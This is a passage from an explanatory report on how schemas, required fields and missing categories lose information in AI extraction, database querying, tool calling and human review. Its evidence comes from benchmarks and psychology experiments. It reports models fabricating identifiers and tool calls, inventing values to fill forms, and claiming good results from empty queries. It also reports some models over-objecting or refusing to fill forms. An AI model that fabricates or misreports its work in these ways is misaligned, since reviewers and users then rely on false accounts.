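Direct extraction, where the model writes triples as it reads, beat KGGen with every model. KGGen first lists the entities in a text and then looks for relations among them, so it can lose a fact that involves anything missing from the list. Choi and colleagues attribute the result to this early commitment to a list of entities. Their comparison supports this explanation, because both methods ended with the same step of merging synonyms. Their own method delays the commitment by having the model first write questions and answers about the document (who, what, when, where, why and how) and only then turn the answers into triples.

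All of these methods are *schema-free*, which the survey *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (2025) defines as extraction without a predefined ontology or relation schema. The losses in the table occurred even though the model could create any entity or relation. A fixed schema adds further losses. If the city's ontology has no type for a tenant's business, even a perfect extractor will leave out the nursery. Neither MINE study included a fixed schema, so they don't show how large this extra loss is on the same documents.

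Fixed schemas are more consistent. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) notes that schema-free methods often fragment their vocabulary. One surveyor's nursery might be labelled "hosts childcare" and another's "has daycare upstairs", so a search for the first label would miss the second. Merging labels afterwards can combine things that should stay separate. KGGen merged "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses", which seems fine, but Mo and colleagues acknowledge that KGGen sometimes merges too much. A program that merged children's nurseries with plant nurseries would create a category that nobody had chosen.

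Designers who use a fixed schema can get more out of it by defining its types in the prompt. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026) compared prompts that only named each type with prompts that also defined it, for example by explaining that "Power" meant a value of electrical power. The definitions improved entity extraction for every model tested and helped particularly with relations. But definitions can't make up for categories the schema lacks.

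Accuracy also depends on the source documents. If the surveyors' reports are scans, the model has to read the values from an image. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), the best model for images got 67% of values right, and the best for audio recordings got only 24%. Most models still produced correctly formatted output at least 80% of the time. A reviewer would have to open the scan to tell a wrong floor area in the right format from a correct one.

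### Asking the database a question it cannot answer

Once the database exists, people can ask questions about it through *text-to-SQL*, in which a language model receives a schema and a question in ordinary language and writes a database query. Ontologies can improve accuracy on questions the data can answer, as a later section describes. But if someone at the safety agency asks which industrial buildings have children in them, no query on the tax office's records can answer the question.

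*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) calls a question *unanswerable* if no valid query for it exists, and *ambiguous* if two or more valid queries could give different results. In its example, a university database has tables for students, teachers and courses. A request for the administrative staff in engineering is unanswerable because the schema has no staff table. A request for "recent courses" is ambiguous because nobody has said how recent.

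Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, tested 16 models on 1,800 flawed questions, along with the 1,800 sound questions they had made them from. In most cases they altered the question, and in 200 they left the question alone and hid part of the schema it needed. Each model answered under three instructions of increasing strength. These are the averages:

| Instruction to the model | Flaws noticed | Sound questions for which it wrote a query |
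|---|---|---|
| Write a query to answer the question | 32% | 99% |
| The question may contain errors, so check it first | 67% | 90% |
| The question is flawed, so explain the problem | 93% | 52% |

With the plain instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, noticing 49% of the flaws, and GPT-6.1 Sol noticed 42%. The strongest instruction raised every model's score, but partly because the models accepted what it said without checking. With that instruction, Qwen3.5-397B noticed 97% of the flaws but wrote queries for only 0.4% of the sound questions. It objected to nearly everything, so a reviewer could learn very little from its objections.

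Models seem to be better at noticing that a question contradicts the schema than that part of the schema is missing. With the milder warning, they noticed 92% of the questions that contradicted the schema, such as a request for an actor's email address when the database has no emails. They noticed 59% of the cases where the researchers had hidden part of the schema, and 24% of ambiguous questions.

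To find out what models do when they miss a flaw, Lin and colleagues had two other models classify 8,000 of the failures. In 73% of them, both judges found that the model had added an assumption that neither the question nor the schema supported, such as a made-up threshold or a stand-in for the thing requested. For example, when a question mentioned "person with id 5" and the schema didn't specify who counted as a person, a model might assume, without saying so, that it meant an actor. The sample left out the hidden-schema cases, so the 73% does not measure how often a model substitutes the nearest column for one that is missing.

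In another 11% of the failures, the model was wrong about what the database contained. Sometimes it saw a few example rows and treated them as the whole table. This applies the closed-world assumption to a sample, where it is never justified. Under the strongest instruction, such mistakes made up 58% of the failures, so the model's extra vigilance sometimes led it to find problems that didn't exist.

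Sullutrone and colleagues gave models more options. They tested nine open models and Claude Haiku 5.5, each of which could write a query, explain why the question had no answer, or ask up to three questions of a simulated user who had the missing information. On unanswerable questions based on one standard collection of databases, the models gave an acceptable explanation 82% of the time, far better than *PremiseSQL* would suggest. The most likely reason is that the prompt described the three types of question and the right response to each, which made declining an explicit option.

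The models did much worse on ambiguous questions, mistaking about half of them for answerable ones. When a model made this mistake, it asked the user for clarification in only 15% of conversations. When the researchers told it the correct type, it asked in 80% of conversations about the same questions.

Models were much more accurate when they could ask for clarification. Even with the correct type supplied, models that had to answer immediately got 20% of the ambiguous questions right, compared with 65% when they could ask and 72% when they had the clarification from the start. The 20% figure is low partly by design, because each ambiguous question came from two simulated users who meant different things, and a guess could usually satisfy only one of them.

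The models also tended to make the same guesses. On questions where at least five models each leaned towards one reading, 94% of those models leaned towards the same one. If an agency has a second model check the first model's queries, the two may therefore agree because they share an unstated assumption.

The benchmarks contain errors. Two experts checked a sample of 130 questions from *ABISS* and judged 83% of the reference queries, which serve as the answer key, to be correct. The accuracy figures are therefore rough, although comparisons between models on the same questions are more reliable. *ABISS* labels a question "unanswerable" when a panel of three models fails to find a valid query, so a better model might find one and lose marks for it.

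*PremiseSQL* has a related weakness because it counts all 1,800 original questions as sound. For 74 of them, the reference query did not produce a reliable result. On the rest, the models' queries matched the reference result only 71% of the time under the plain instruction. Most of these mismatches are probably the models' mistakes, but some could come from bad references or from real ambiguity in the original question. A model that correctly objected to such a question would lose marks. Good flawed questions are also hard to write in bulk. On average, human reviewers rejected 65% of the candidates that had already passed a language model's check.

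A query can also run without error and return nothing. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent built on Qwen3-32B that analysed data from a simulated factory. When asked about quality problems at the bonding station, the agent made up a plausible identifier for the station. The query returned zero rows, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a controlled test, the model invented 43% of the identifiers it supplied across 72 calls.

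A drop-down menu of station identifiers would have prevented that error, because the factory knows all its stations. Fixed lists work well when the designer can list every case, but it is much harder to list every reason someone might be worried about a building.

### When the right tool is missing

Agents act by calling functions, and sometimes none of the available functions does what the user wants. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard public test of function calling, has an "irrelevance" category in which a model gets a question and some functions that can't help with it. The model passes if it makes no call. The leaderboard's later tests also include missing-function conversations, in which the tester withholds a needed function until a later turn.

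*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) argues that the irrelevance test is too easy, because the tools offered often have nothing to do with the question. It also objects that the test does not score what the model does instead of calling a tool. Some of the paper's own questions are closer mismatches, such as a request for a student's grades when the only tool looks up student records. Others leave out a detail that the tool requires. The model can call a tool, ask a follow-up question, say it can't answer, or answer directly. Answering directly is always wrong, because every question needs a tool.

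GPT-4o scored 84% on the irrelevance test and 61% on *When2Call*. When it had no tools, it still tried to call one 26% of the time, although its sample contained only 18 such questions. Llama 3.1 8B did so 67% of the time on 258 questions.

These models are now old, but the training experiment in the same paper is still relevant. Ross and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse responses, and its rate of calling nonexistent tools fell from 19% to 1.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary function calls stayed at about 62%. Adding good examples to a smaller model's training data also reduced the invented calls, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary calls by six points because the model became too reluctant to call anything. So developers can train a model to report that it lacks a tool, but they have to balance the training so that it still calls the tools it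 has.

Sometimes the function exists but the user has left out a value it requires. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews a 2024 study which found that models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the missing one. Some small open models still do this. In *System 1 agents* (2026), about 10% of Qwen3.5-27B's 1,751 calls contained an invented value. Only two calls broke the schema, so an automatic check that every input has the right type would have passed almost all of the invented values. Four other general-purpose models in the comparison invented values in 5.5% to 17.9% of their calls, while six agents, including decider-4b, invented none.

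### When the form requires an answer

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) isolated the effect of the form itself. The main test used 40 invented social media posts, each showing its number of likes and replies but not the text of the replies. Usman asked 13 models how people were reacting, which nobody can tell from that information.

Each model answered in three formats: ordinary prose, a form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or null in every field, and a form that required a value in every field. The table shows how often the models invented a reaction.

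| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 could evidently detect that it had no evidence, since its prose answers stated this. When the fields were required, it reported a mood and listed themes from replies it had not been given. Haiku's zero came from refusing to fill in the form in all 40 trials. It wrote a paragraph of explanation instead, which most software would treat as a crash. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials.

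Telling models not to guess did not reliably help. When Usman added an instruction not to infer sentiment, GPT-5.5 still invented a reaction every time under the required form, while one open model, phi-4, stopped inventing reactions completely. This part used only ten trials per model.

In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in forms about customer support calls that had no transcript. It chose a mood for the customer in all 20 cases, usually from hints such as a high priority rating. But it never invented a quotation. It wrote that no quote was available, since that field accepted any text. A menu of moods doesn't allow such a disclaimer unless the designer includes one. The three Claude models invented nothing in this test, even though Sonnet had invented reactions to the posts 90% of the time, so whether a model invents answers on one form is poor evidence of whether it will on another. All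 four models filled in the form correctly when they had the transcript.

The study has a single author, the cases are synthetic, and it did not test newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. The exact rates will have changed. The comparison between formats is still convincing, because the evidence and the question were the same in each format.

Developers sometimes tell models to invent a value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, instructs models that can't fill a required field to choose the first value on the permitted list if the schema has no default. Under this rule, the first value also stands for missing information, so a reader of the output can't tell whether the model found that value in the image or found nothing.

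### The dispute over output formats and reasoning

Researchers also disagree about whether strict formats make models reason worse, even when the right answer fits. The debate began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models of the time on mathematics and word puzzles, in prose and in formats such as JSON, a common text format for structured data. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76% in prose, 75% when the prompt only asked for JSON, and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields.

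Some of the damage came from the order of the output. On one word puzzle, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not help the model reach the answer. But strict formats often helped on classification tasks, where a model had to choose from a fixed set of labels. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, became noticeably better at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the choices prevented stray answers.

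In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt disputed the findings on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. Kurt argued that the comparison between free and constrained output had been unfair. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but later work has largely supported Kurt's objection.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposed a compromise in which the model reasons freely and the software enforces a format only on the final answer. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) then examined where the losses come from. The researchers tested eleven open models with and without enforcement, keeping the prompt and expected format the same. Accuracy was as good or better with enforcement. Models that reasoned inside a JSON field often did worse than models that reasoned in prose, but the researchers attribute that to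 the prompt, not the enforcement.

They also give a short proof. Enforcement software works on *tokens*, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. At each step it blocks every token that the format forbids and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to 1. Let P be the probability that the model would have given the correct answer without enforcement. Let Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T be the share of probability on permitted tokens at each step on the way to that answer. With enforcement, the probability of the correct answer becomes

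P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Every Z is at most 1, so the result is at least P. The gain is largest where the model would otherwise have produced forbidden output.

The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer. If it doesn't, enforcing the format reduces the correct answer's probability to zero and scales up only the probabilities of wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues state this assumption and say that it usually holds in practice, because designers can leave the answer field open to any text. It fails when a menu lacks the right value, as in Usman's required forms.

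Structured-output settings can also fail on large schemas. When *ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 extractions from complex documents with the AI companies' own settings turned on, the share with valid output fell from 51% to 37%. The companies' systems rejected some schemas outright. Without these settings, a model could skip a difficult section or leave it null and still get the rest right.

### An agent with four reasons to choose from

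Suppose the safety agency gives its agent access to the tax office's archive and a function called `flag_case`, which sends a building to a reviewer. The function's tool schema requires one of four reasons: "overdue inspection", "open violation", "fire reported" or "wrong address". The agent reads the surveyor's report on 14 Mill Lane, finds the nursery on the second page, and correctly decides that someone should look at the building.

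None of the four permitted reasons is the true one. Suppose, for simplicity, that each reason is a single token and that the model, if free to choose, would give "nursery upstairs" 80% of the time, "overdue inspection" 10%, "open violation" 6%, "fire reported" 3% and "wrong address" 1%. Enforcing the schema excludes "nursery upstairs" and multiplies the probability of each other reason by five, because together they total only 20%. "Overdue inspection" therefore rises from 10% to 50% and becomes the most likely entry.

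The log then shows that the agent flagged 14 Mill Lane for an overdue inspection and that the call succeeded. The reviewer opens the record and sees that the last inspection was in 2019. If the city inspects industrial buildings every ten years, the next inspection isn't due until 2029, so the reviewer closes the case as a mistake. The stated reason was false, but the agent was right to flag the building, and now nobody visits the nursery. An auditor who later counts the closed cases may conclude that the agent miscalculates inspection dates.

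A different design for the reason field would change what the reviewer sees.

| Design of the reason field | What an honest agent can enter | What the reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Four values, one required | "Overdue inspection" | A false reason |
| Four values or null | Null | The agent flagged the building without giving a listed reason |
| Four values or "other" | "Other" | The reason is not on the list |
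| Four values or "other, explain" | "Other: nursery upstairs, 24 children, surveyor's report, page 2" | The reason, and where to check it |

A null is better than a false reason because it may prompt the reviewer to open the file. But a null is ambiguous, since the agent may have had an unlisted reason or no reason, or a fault may have wiped the field. An entry of "Other" removes some of that doubt. Only the explanation tells the reviewer about the nursery, and the page number lets them confirm it in a minute.

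Whether the agent would use the new option depends on the model. In Usman's test, GPT-5.5 used such an option every time it had one, while the open models mostly ignored it. Usman also ran five of the open models with software that enforced the format and permitted "insufficient evidence". They never chose it in the three most important fields, and chose it 12 times in a less important fourth. An agency that adds "other, explain" should therefore test its own agent on cases where "other" is correct. The agent could also invent the explanation, which is a good reason to require a page number.

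### What the trace records

Besides the flag, there is usually a longer log, called a *trace*, that lists the steps of the agent's run. OpenTelemetry, an open standard that many companies use to monitor software, has conventions for tracing AI agents. They define entries for language model calls, agent runs and tool executions, with details such as timing and errors. A tool entry includes the tool's name, but storing the inputs and results is optional because they may contain sensitive data. Some laws require operators to keep logs, as a later section explains, but that duty doesn't settle which of these details the logs include.

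These entries describe the agent's actions, and none of them is for recording that the menu lacked a value the agent needed. At Mill Lane, the call to `flag_case` met every requirement of the tool schema, so the trace shows a success and no error. If the model wrote "there is no option for a nursery" while reasoning, and the operator stored that text, a reviewer could find the sentence.

However, a model's text does not reliably show which tools ran. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 models gave wrong answers, and counted how often they fabricated the use of a tool. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for a small open model, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%.

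The surrounding software contributed to the errors. In nearly all of the wrong runs where a proprietary model used no tool, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The software accepted the final answer and stopped before the tool could run, so the answer contained the model's prediction of the tool's result. A reviewer can catch this by checking that each result in the model's text has a matching tool entry.

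The same check could reveal the nursery. If the agency stores tool results, the trace for 14 Mill Lane shows the agent opening the surveyor's report just before it raised the flag, and the log includes the report's second page. A reviewer who wondered why an agent would read a valuation report to work out an inspection date might scroll up and find the mention of the 24 children. With only the flag, the reviewer would first have to think of looking for the report.

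## Do people notice what is missing from the information they are shown?

A reviewer who knows that nurseries exist may still not think of them when they are missing from the screen. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the 1970s, mostly in experiments with students and shoppers or with problems about broken-down cars. The results are fairly consistent, but few of the experiments involved a database.

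### A car that will not start

A *fault tree* is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Engineers draw them to estimate the risks of nuclear reactors and waste stores, and someone has to decide which branches to include. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing. They also described the experiment in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

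The full tree had six branches for reasons a car might not start: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 such failures belonged on each branch. Ninety-three students saw the full tree, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All the students were told in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

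Students with the full tree assigned 39.0 failures to the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 7.8 to "other". Students who didn't see those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8 under "other", but they put 14.0. The researchers repeated this part of the test with professional mechanics who had an average of about 15 years of experience.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" if people had noticed | "Other" in fact | Share of the removed failures that reached "other" |
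|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8 | 14.0 | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1 | 22.7 | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1 | 21.5 | 41% |

Deleting the three branches and scaling up the rest to total 100 gives 43.2 for the battery, 31.6 for fuel, 12.4 for the engine and 12.8 for "other". The first group's answers were very close to this, at 43.2, 30.9, 11.6 and 14.0. Format-enforcing software does the same calculation on an AI agent's possible next words, removing those the format doesn't allow and scaling up the probabilities of the rest.

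Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing failures to "other", compared with 16% for students given the same deletion. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and they still did not account for more than half of the missing failures.

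A follow-up study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason. Leaving hazards off a list can therefore make the whole system look safer, as well as shift blame among the hazards that remain.

Deleting a branch from a tree is much like deleting a permitted value from a drop-down menu. The participants had some advantages over the reviewer of 14 Mill Lane: an "other" line, a note that the list was incomplete, and their own experience of cars. But they were estimating averages over many breakdowns rather than considering a particular car, and they faced no consequences for being wrong.

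### Why the missing branches disappear

Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to *availability*, the habit of judging something more likely when examples come to mind easily. The faults shown in the tree come to mind easily, but people have to remember the others unaided.

Newspapers may have a similar effect. *Facts vs. Fears* summarises a study in which researchers counted stories about causes of death in two American newspapers over alternate months of a year. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. People estimated that accidents and diseases killed about the same number. Their estimates were closely correlated with the number of deaths the papers reported, even after the researchers controlled for the true figures. The papers may have been following their readers' interests,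 so the correlation doesn't prove that coverage caused the errors. But readers who know that newspapers over-report dramatic deaths apparently don't correct for it nearly enough.

Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, offered a rival explanation based on ambiguity. People may stretch the remaining categories to cover what is missing. Someone who thinks of a loose ignition wire, and finds no ignition branch, might file it under "battery" because both are electrical. On this account, they remember the fault but put it in the closest available category, as the tax clerk did with the nursery.

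Another possibility is *credibility*. People may assume that whoever drew the tree knew about cars and included everything important, so "other" must be small. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate the three explanations. They varied the cover story's credibility and, to isolate the effect of availability, separately observed which causes people came up with.

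The follow-up study is evidence that ambiguity is not the whole explanation. If people had only moved the missing faults to other branches, their estimate of how often cars fail to start should have stayed the same, but it fell. Availability and credibility can both explain the drop.

The safety agency's remedy depends on the cause. If reviewers don't think of nurseries, naming them on the screen should help. If clerks stretch categories, they need clearer definitions or more categories. If reviewers trust the list too much, the agency could tell them that the tax office drew it up to match three tax rates.

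Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler fitted results like these into a general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

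s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose someone replaces a general description A with its named parts, A₁ and A₂. The theory holds that the parts have at least as much support between them as the general description had:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The fault-tree figures give an idea of how much is lost in a description as general as "all other problems". If each line's share in the full tree is its support, battery, fuel and engine have 53.3 between them, and "other" has 7.8. For "other" to reach 14.0% in the pruned tree, its support has to be about 8.7, because 8.7 / (8.7 + 53.3) is 14.0%. The starting, ignition and mischief branches had a support of 39.0 when they were named in the full tree, but added about 0.9 to "other" when they were unnamed in the pruned tree. The same calculation for the mechanics gives 9.3 out of 38.1.

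The "other" option on forms therefore does very little to help a person who hasn't yet thought of nurseries, although an AI agent that has already found the nursery can use "other, explain" to report it.

### Omission neglect

Consumer researchers found a similar pattern in how people judge products. David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and colleagues call it *omission neglect*. In a typical experiment, people read a short description that leaves out important features of a product, such as a camera, and then rate the product. People who overlook the gap tend to give strong ratings based on the few features they have seen, while those who notice it give more moderate ratings.

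Their research also identifies conditions that reduce the neglect. People who know a product well are more likely to notice a gap, because they know what a full description contains. An explicit warning that information is missing also helps. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues reported in *Contextual Influences on Judgment Based on Limited Information* (1997) that comparison helps too, because gaps in a description are easier to notice next to a fuller one.

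Comparing database records of the same type doesn't reveal a missing field, because they all have the same fields. A reviewer could compare 14 Mill Lane with all 5,999 other buildings and find no sign that the occupants are missing. The reviewer has to compare the record with something built on a different schema. A reviewer who saw the childcare licensing office's form next to the tax office's record would probably notice that the form has a question about children and the record doesn't.

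*Debiasing Omission Neglect* (Kardes and colleagues, 2006) suggests a remedy that doesn't need a second database. People were more sensitive to missing information when they considered their criteria before seeing the description. A safety reviewer could do this by writing down what makes a fire dangerous before opening the record. "People who can't get out by themselves" would probably be near the top of the list, but the record doesn't include that information.

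These experiments usually concern a single judgment about an unfamiliar product. A reviewer's expertise in buildings should help them notice missing information, but after seeing hundreds of records with the same fields, they may have stopped expecting anything else, as Kent suggested about users of a data model.

### When the person can see what the model cannot

Experiments with algorithms often give the person information that the model lacks. In *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams* (2022), Hemmer and colleagues asked people to estimate house prices with help from a model. The people could see photographs of the houses, which the model did not have, and used them to adjust its estimates. The adjusted estimates were more accurate than those of either the people or the model alone.

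In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested whether it helps to tell people what a model is missing. They recruited 664 people to estimate the prices of houses in an unnamed American town. For each house, people saw eight facts and a model's estimate. The model used only five of the facts, leaving out the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. Its accuracy was 70%, and would have been 81% with all eight facts.

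Everyone practised on 12 houses, seeing the true price after each one, and then estimated 12 more without feedback. One group got no reminder. Another learned at the start which three facts the model lacked. For the last group, the screen also highlighted those facts in yellow next to every house.

| Reminder | How much closer people came to the true price than the model did, on average |
|---|---|
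| None | $17,466 |
| Once, at the start | $15,560 |
| Next to every house | $20,226 |

People beat the model in every group, but neither kind of reminder significantly improved their accuracy overall. Among the less experienced participants, who made up about three quarters of the sample, the single reminder increased errors. Holstein and colleagues suspect it prompted these people to adjust their estimates without helping them adjust correctly. Repeating the reminder next to each house seemed to prevent this.

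The constant reminder did change how participants with experience browsing houses used the model. Without it, many of them were dismissive of the model. One participant in the group with the single reminder wrote that its predictions were no help at all, "especially since they were missing information". With a reminder next to every house, the experienced participants more often started from the model's estimate and adjusted it for the facts it lacked.

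One reason for the weak effect on accuracy is that most people didn't need the reminder. In their final comments, 80% mentioned using at least one of the three facts. Eight facts are easy to read through, and the practice round showed people where the model went wrong. Holstein and colleagues think reminders may matter more when the list is longer.

The agency's reviewer would have a longer list and worse feedback. The agency finds out what is inside a building only if it sends an inspector, which statisticians call the *selective labels problem*. A reviewer who wrongly approves a low rank may therefore never learn of the mistake, and even a hundred such approvals could all seem correct.

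A more basic difference is that the facts the model lacked were on the participants' screens, with their values filled in. That matches a case where the person who built an agent left out a property that the reviewer can still see. At Mill Lane, neither the agent nor the reviewer has the fact, so there is nothing to highlight in yellow. The nearest equivalent would be a sentence such as "This record does not show who uses the building". The house-price experiment suggests making this sentence specific and putting it next to the relevant decision, but it can't show whether reviewers would act on it.

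### The child-welfare screeners

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and choose which ones to send for investigation. Since August 2016 an algorithm has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child will end up in care is high enough, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

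For a while, many of the scores were wrong because some live database queries returned zeros for things that had happened. The algorithm treated missing history as no history, a closed-world assumption that was false here. The errors were usually small, but some were large enough to change whether a case needed a supervisor's approval.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the county adopted the tool. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. The investigators' later findings supported these decisions. Among the cases in this range that screeners sent for investigation, the county provided services to the family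 in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners were worse at catching scores that were too high. They sent 57% of the wrongly flagged cases for investigation, compared with 66% of all flagged cases. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found no strong sign that screeners corrected for overestimates below the highest range of scores.

The data can't show that screeners who overrode a score had noticed it was wrong, although the word "override" suggests they had. A screener who paid more attention to the call than to the score would produce much the same pattern without noticing any error. Screeners were not ignoring the tool, however. Among cases whose correct score was in the mandatory range, the share they sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it. They probably weighed the score along with everything else they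 knew.

De-Arteaga and colleagues believe it mattered that screeners had information from the call and could open the county's records, which contained the correct history. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and it is unclear whether people who started later would do as well. The tool displayed only a score, not its inputs. Showing the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the original file.

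The study was retrospective, so nobody can separate these explanations, but it is still useful to compare it with Mill Lane. The false zeros were wrong values, and the screeners could find the right ones in a few clicks. A caller can also make up for a missing field by mentioning anything, including things no database designer considered. The safety agency's reviewer has no caller, but would be closer to the screeners' position if the screen linked to the surveyor's two-page report.

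Even the screeners were often unsure what information the algorithm had. Holstein and colleagues describe interviews in which screeners said they wanted the interface to make clear how the algorithm's information differed from their own.

### When both read the same record

These results are better than average. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* cites a 2024 meta-analysis which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Part of the difference is probably that the house buyers and the child-welfare screeners had information that the algorithm lacked.

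*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models mathematically how a worker combines their own information with an AI's. The result depends on how much the two overlap, how well the worker accounts for the overlap, and how much weight the worker gives the AI. In this model, a more capable AI can therefore make the team less accurate.

A simplified example shows how neglecting the overlap can make a worker overconfident. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks a building is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The word "industrial" and the other fields make "safe" four times as likely as "dangerous", which is a probability of 80%. The agent then reports that the building is safe. If the reviewer treats this as independent evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. But the agent read the same record, so this counts the tax clerk's entry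 twice, and the probability should still be 80%.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* suggests training AI systems to supply what the person lacks, and helping people give the AI the right weight. At Mill Lane, an agent that summarised the surveyor's report would help the reviewer more than one that ranked the tax records slightly better.

### A matrix for intelligence analysts

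Intelligence agencies have tried to stop analysts from overlooking possibilities by using a method called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a matrix with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, marks how well each piece fits each explanation, and then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. The American and British governments have recommended ACH in their handbooks for analysts.

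Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the technique (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them, chosen at random, received a half-day of ACH training and were told to use it. The other half could work however they liked.

The analysts had to identify which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They learned 12 things about him, such as the language he spoke, and how common each was in each tribe. They also learned that the Acanda made up 5% of the region's population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The best answer was Conda, with a probability of 46%.

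| What the analyst did | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how the conclusion depended on the assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) made analysts more thorough about almost everything the method mentions, but no better at finding the answer. *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports the probabilities these analysts gave, and the ACH group's were also less coherent and marginally less accurate.

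The row about population shares is the most relevant to schemas. Everyone had those figures, but most of the analysts who used the ACH matrix left them out. The matrix has columns for explanations and rows for evidence, but no place for how common each explanation was to begin with. If we work backwards from the published probabilities, the 12 pieces of evidence alone favour the Acanda and the Conda about equally. The Conda are the more likely answer because there are six times as many of them.

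This is the closest this literature comes to an experiment on a missing field. The form's effect can't be isolated, though, because the ACH group differed from the other group in its training and instructions as well as in the form it filled in. About half of the analysts without the form also ignored the population shares, so some of the neglect reflects the ordinary human tendency to ignore base rates.

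The matrices would also have misled an auditor. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that did not match their final matrix. In the other group, the conclusions matched for all 16 analysts whose reasoning the researchers could check. Only five of the ACH group followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation. A completed form can look like a record of someone's reasoning even when they reasoned some other way.

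Defenders of ACH could fairly object that the test left out the method's main purpose. ACH begins by asking analysts to think of every plausible explanation, but here the researchers supplied all four. Dhami and colleagues reply that a tidy problem should have suited ACH, and that they would expect it to do worse on messy ones. That is a reasonable reply about weighing evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the first step helps people think of explanations nobody has given them. The evidence on this is thin. Dhami and colleagues describe two earlier studies of junior engineers, with only 27 participants, in which people using ACH did not consistently come up with more explanations than people using other techniques.

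This suggests that agencies should make checklist questions specific. An instruction to "consider other explanations" relies on the reviewer to think of what is missing. Reviewers are more likely to answer a question that has its own space on the form, such as "Who is in this building during the day, and how do you know?" The form should also show, next to the word "industrial", how common nurseries are in industrial buildings.

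## What part did database design play in intelligence and targeting failures?

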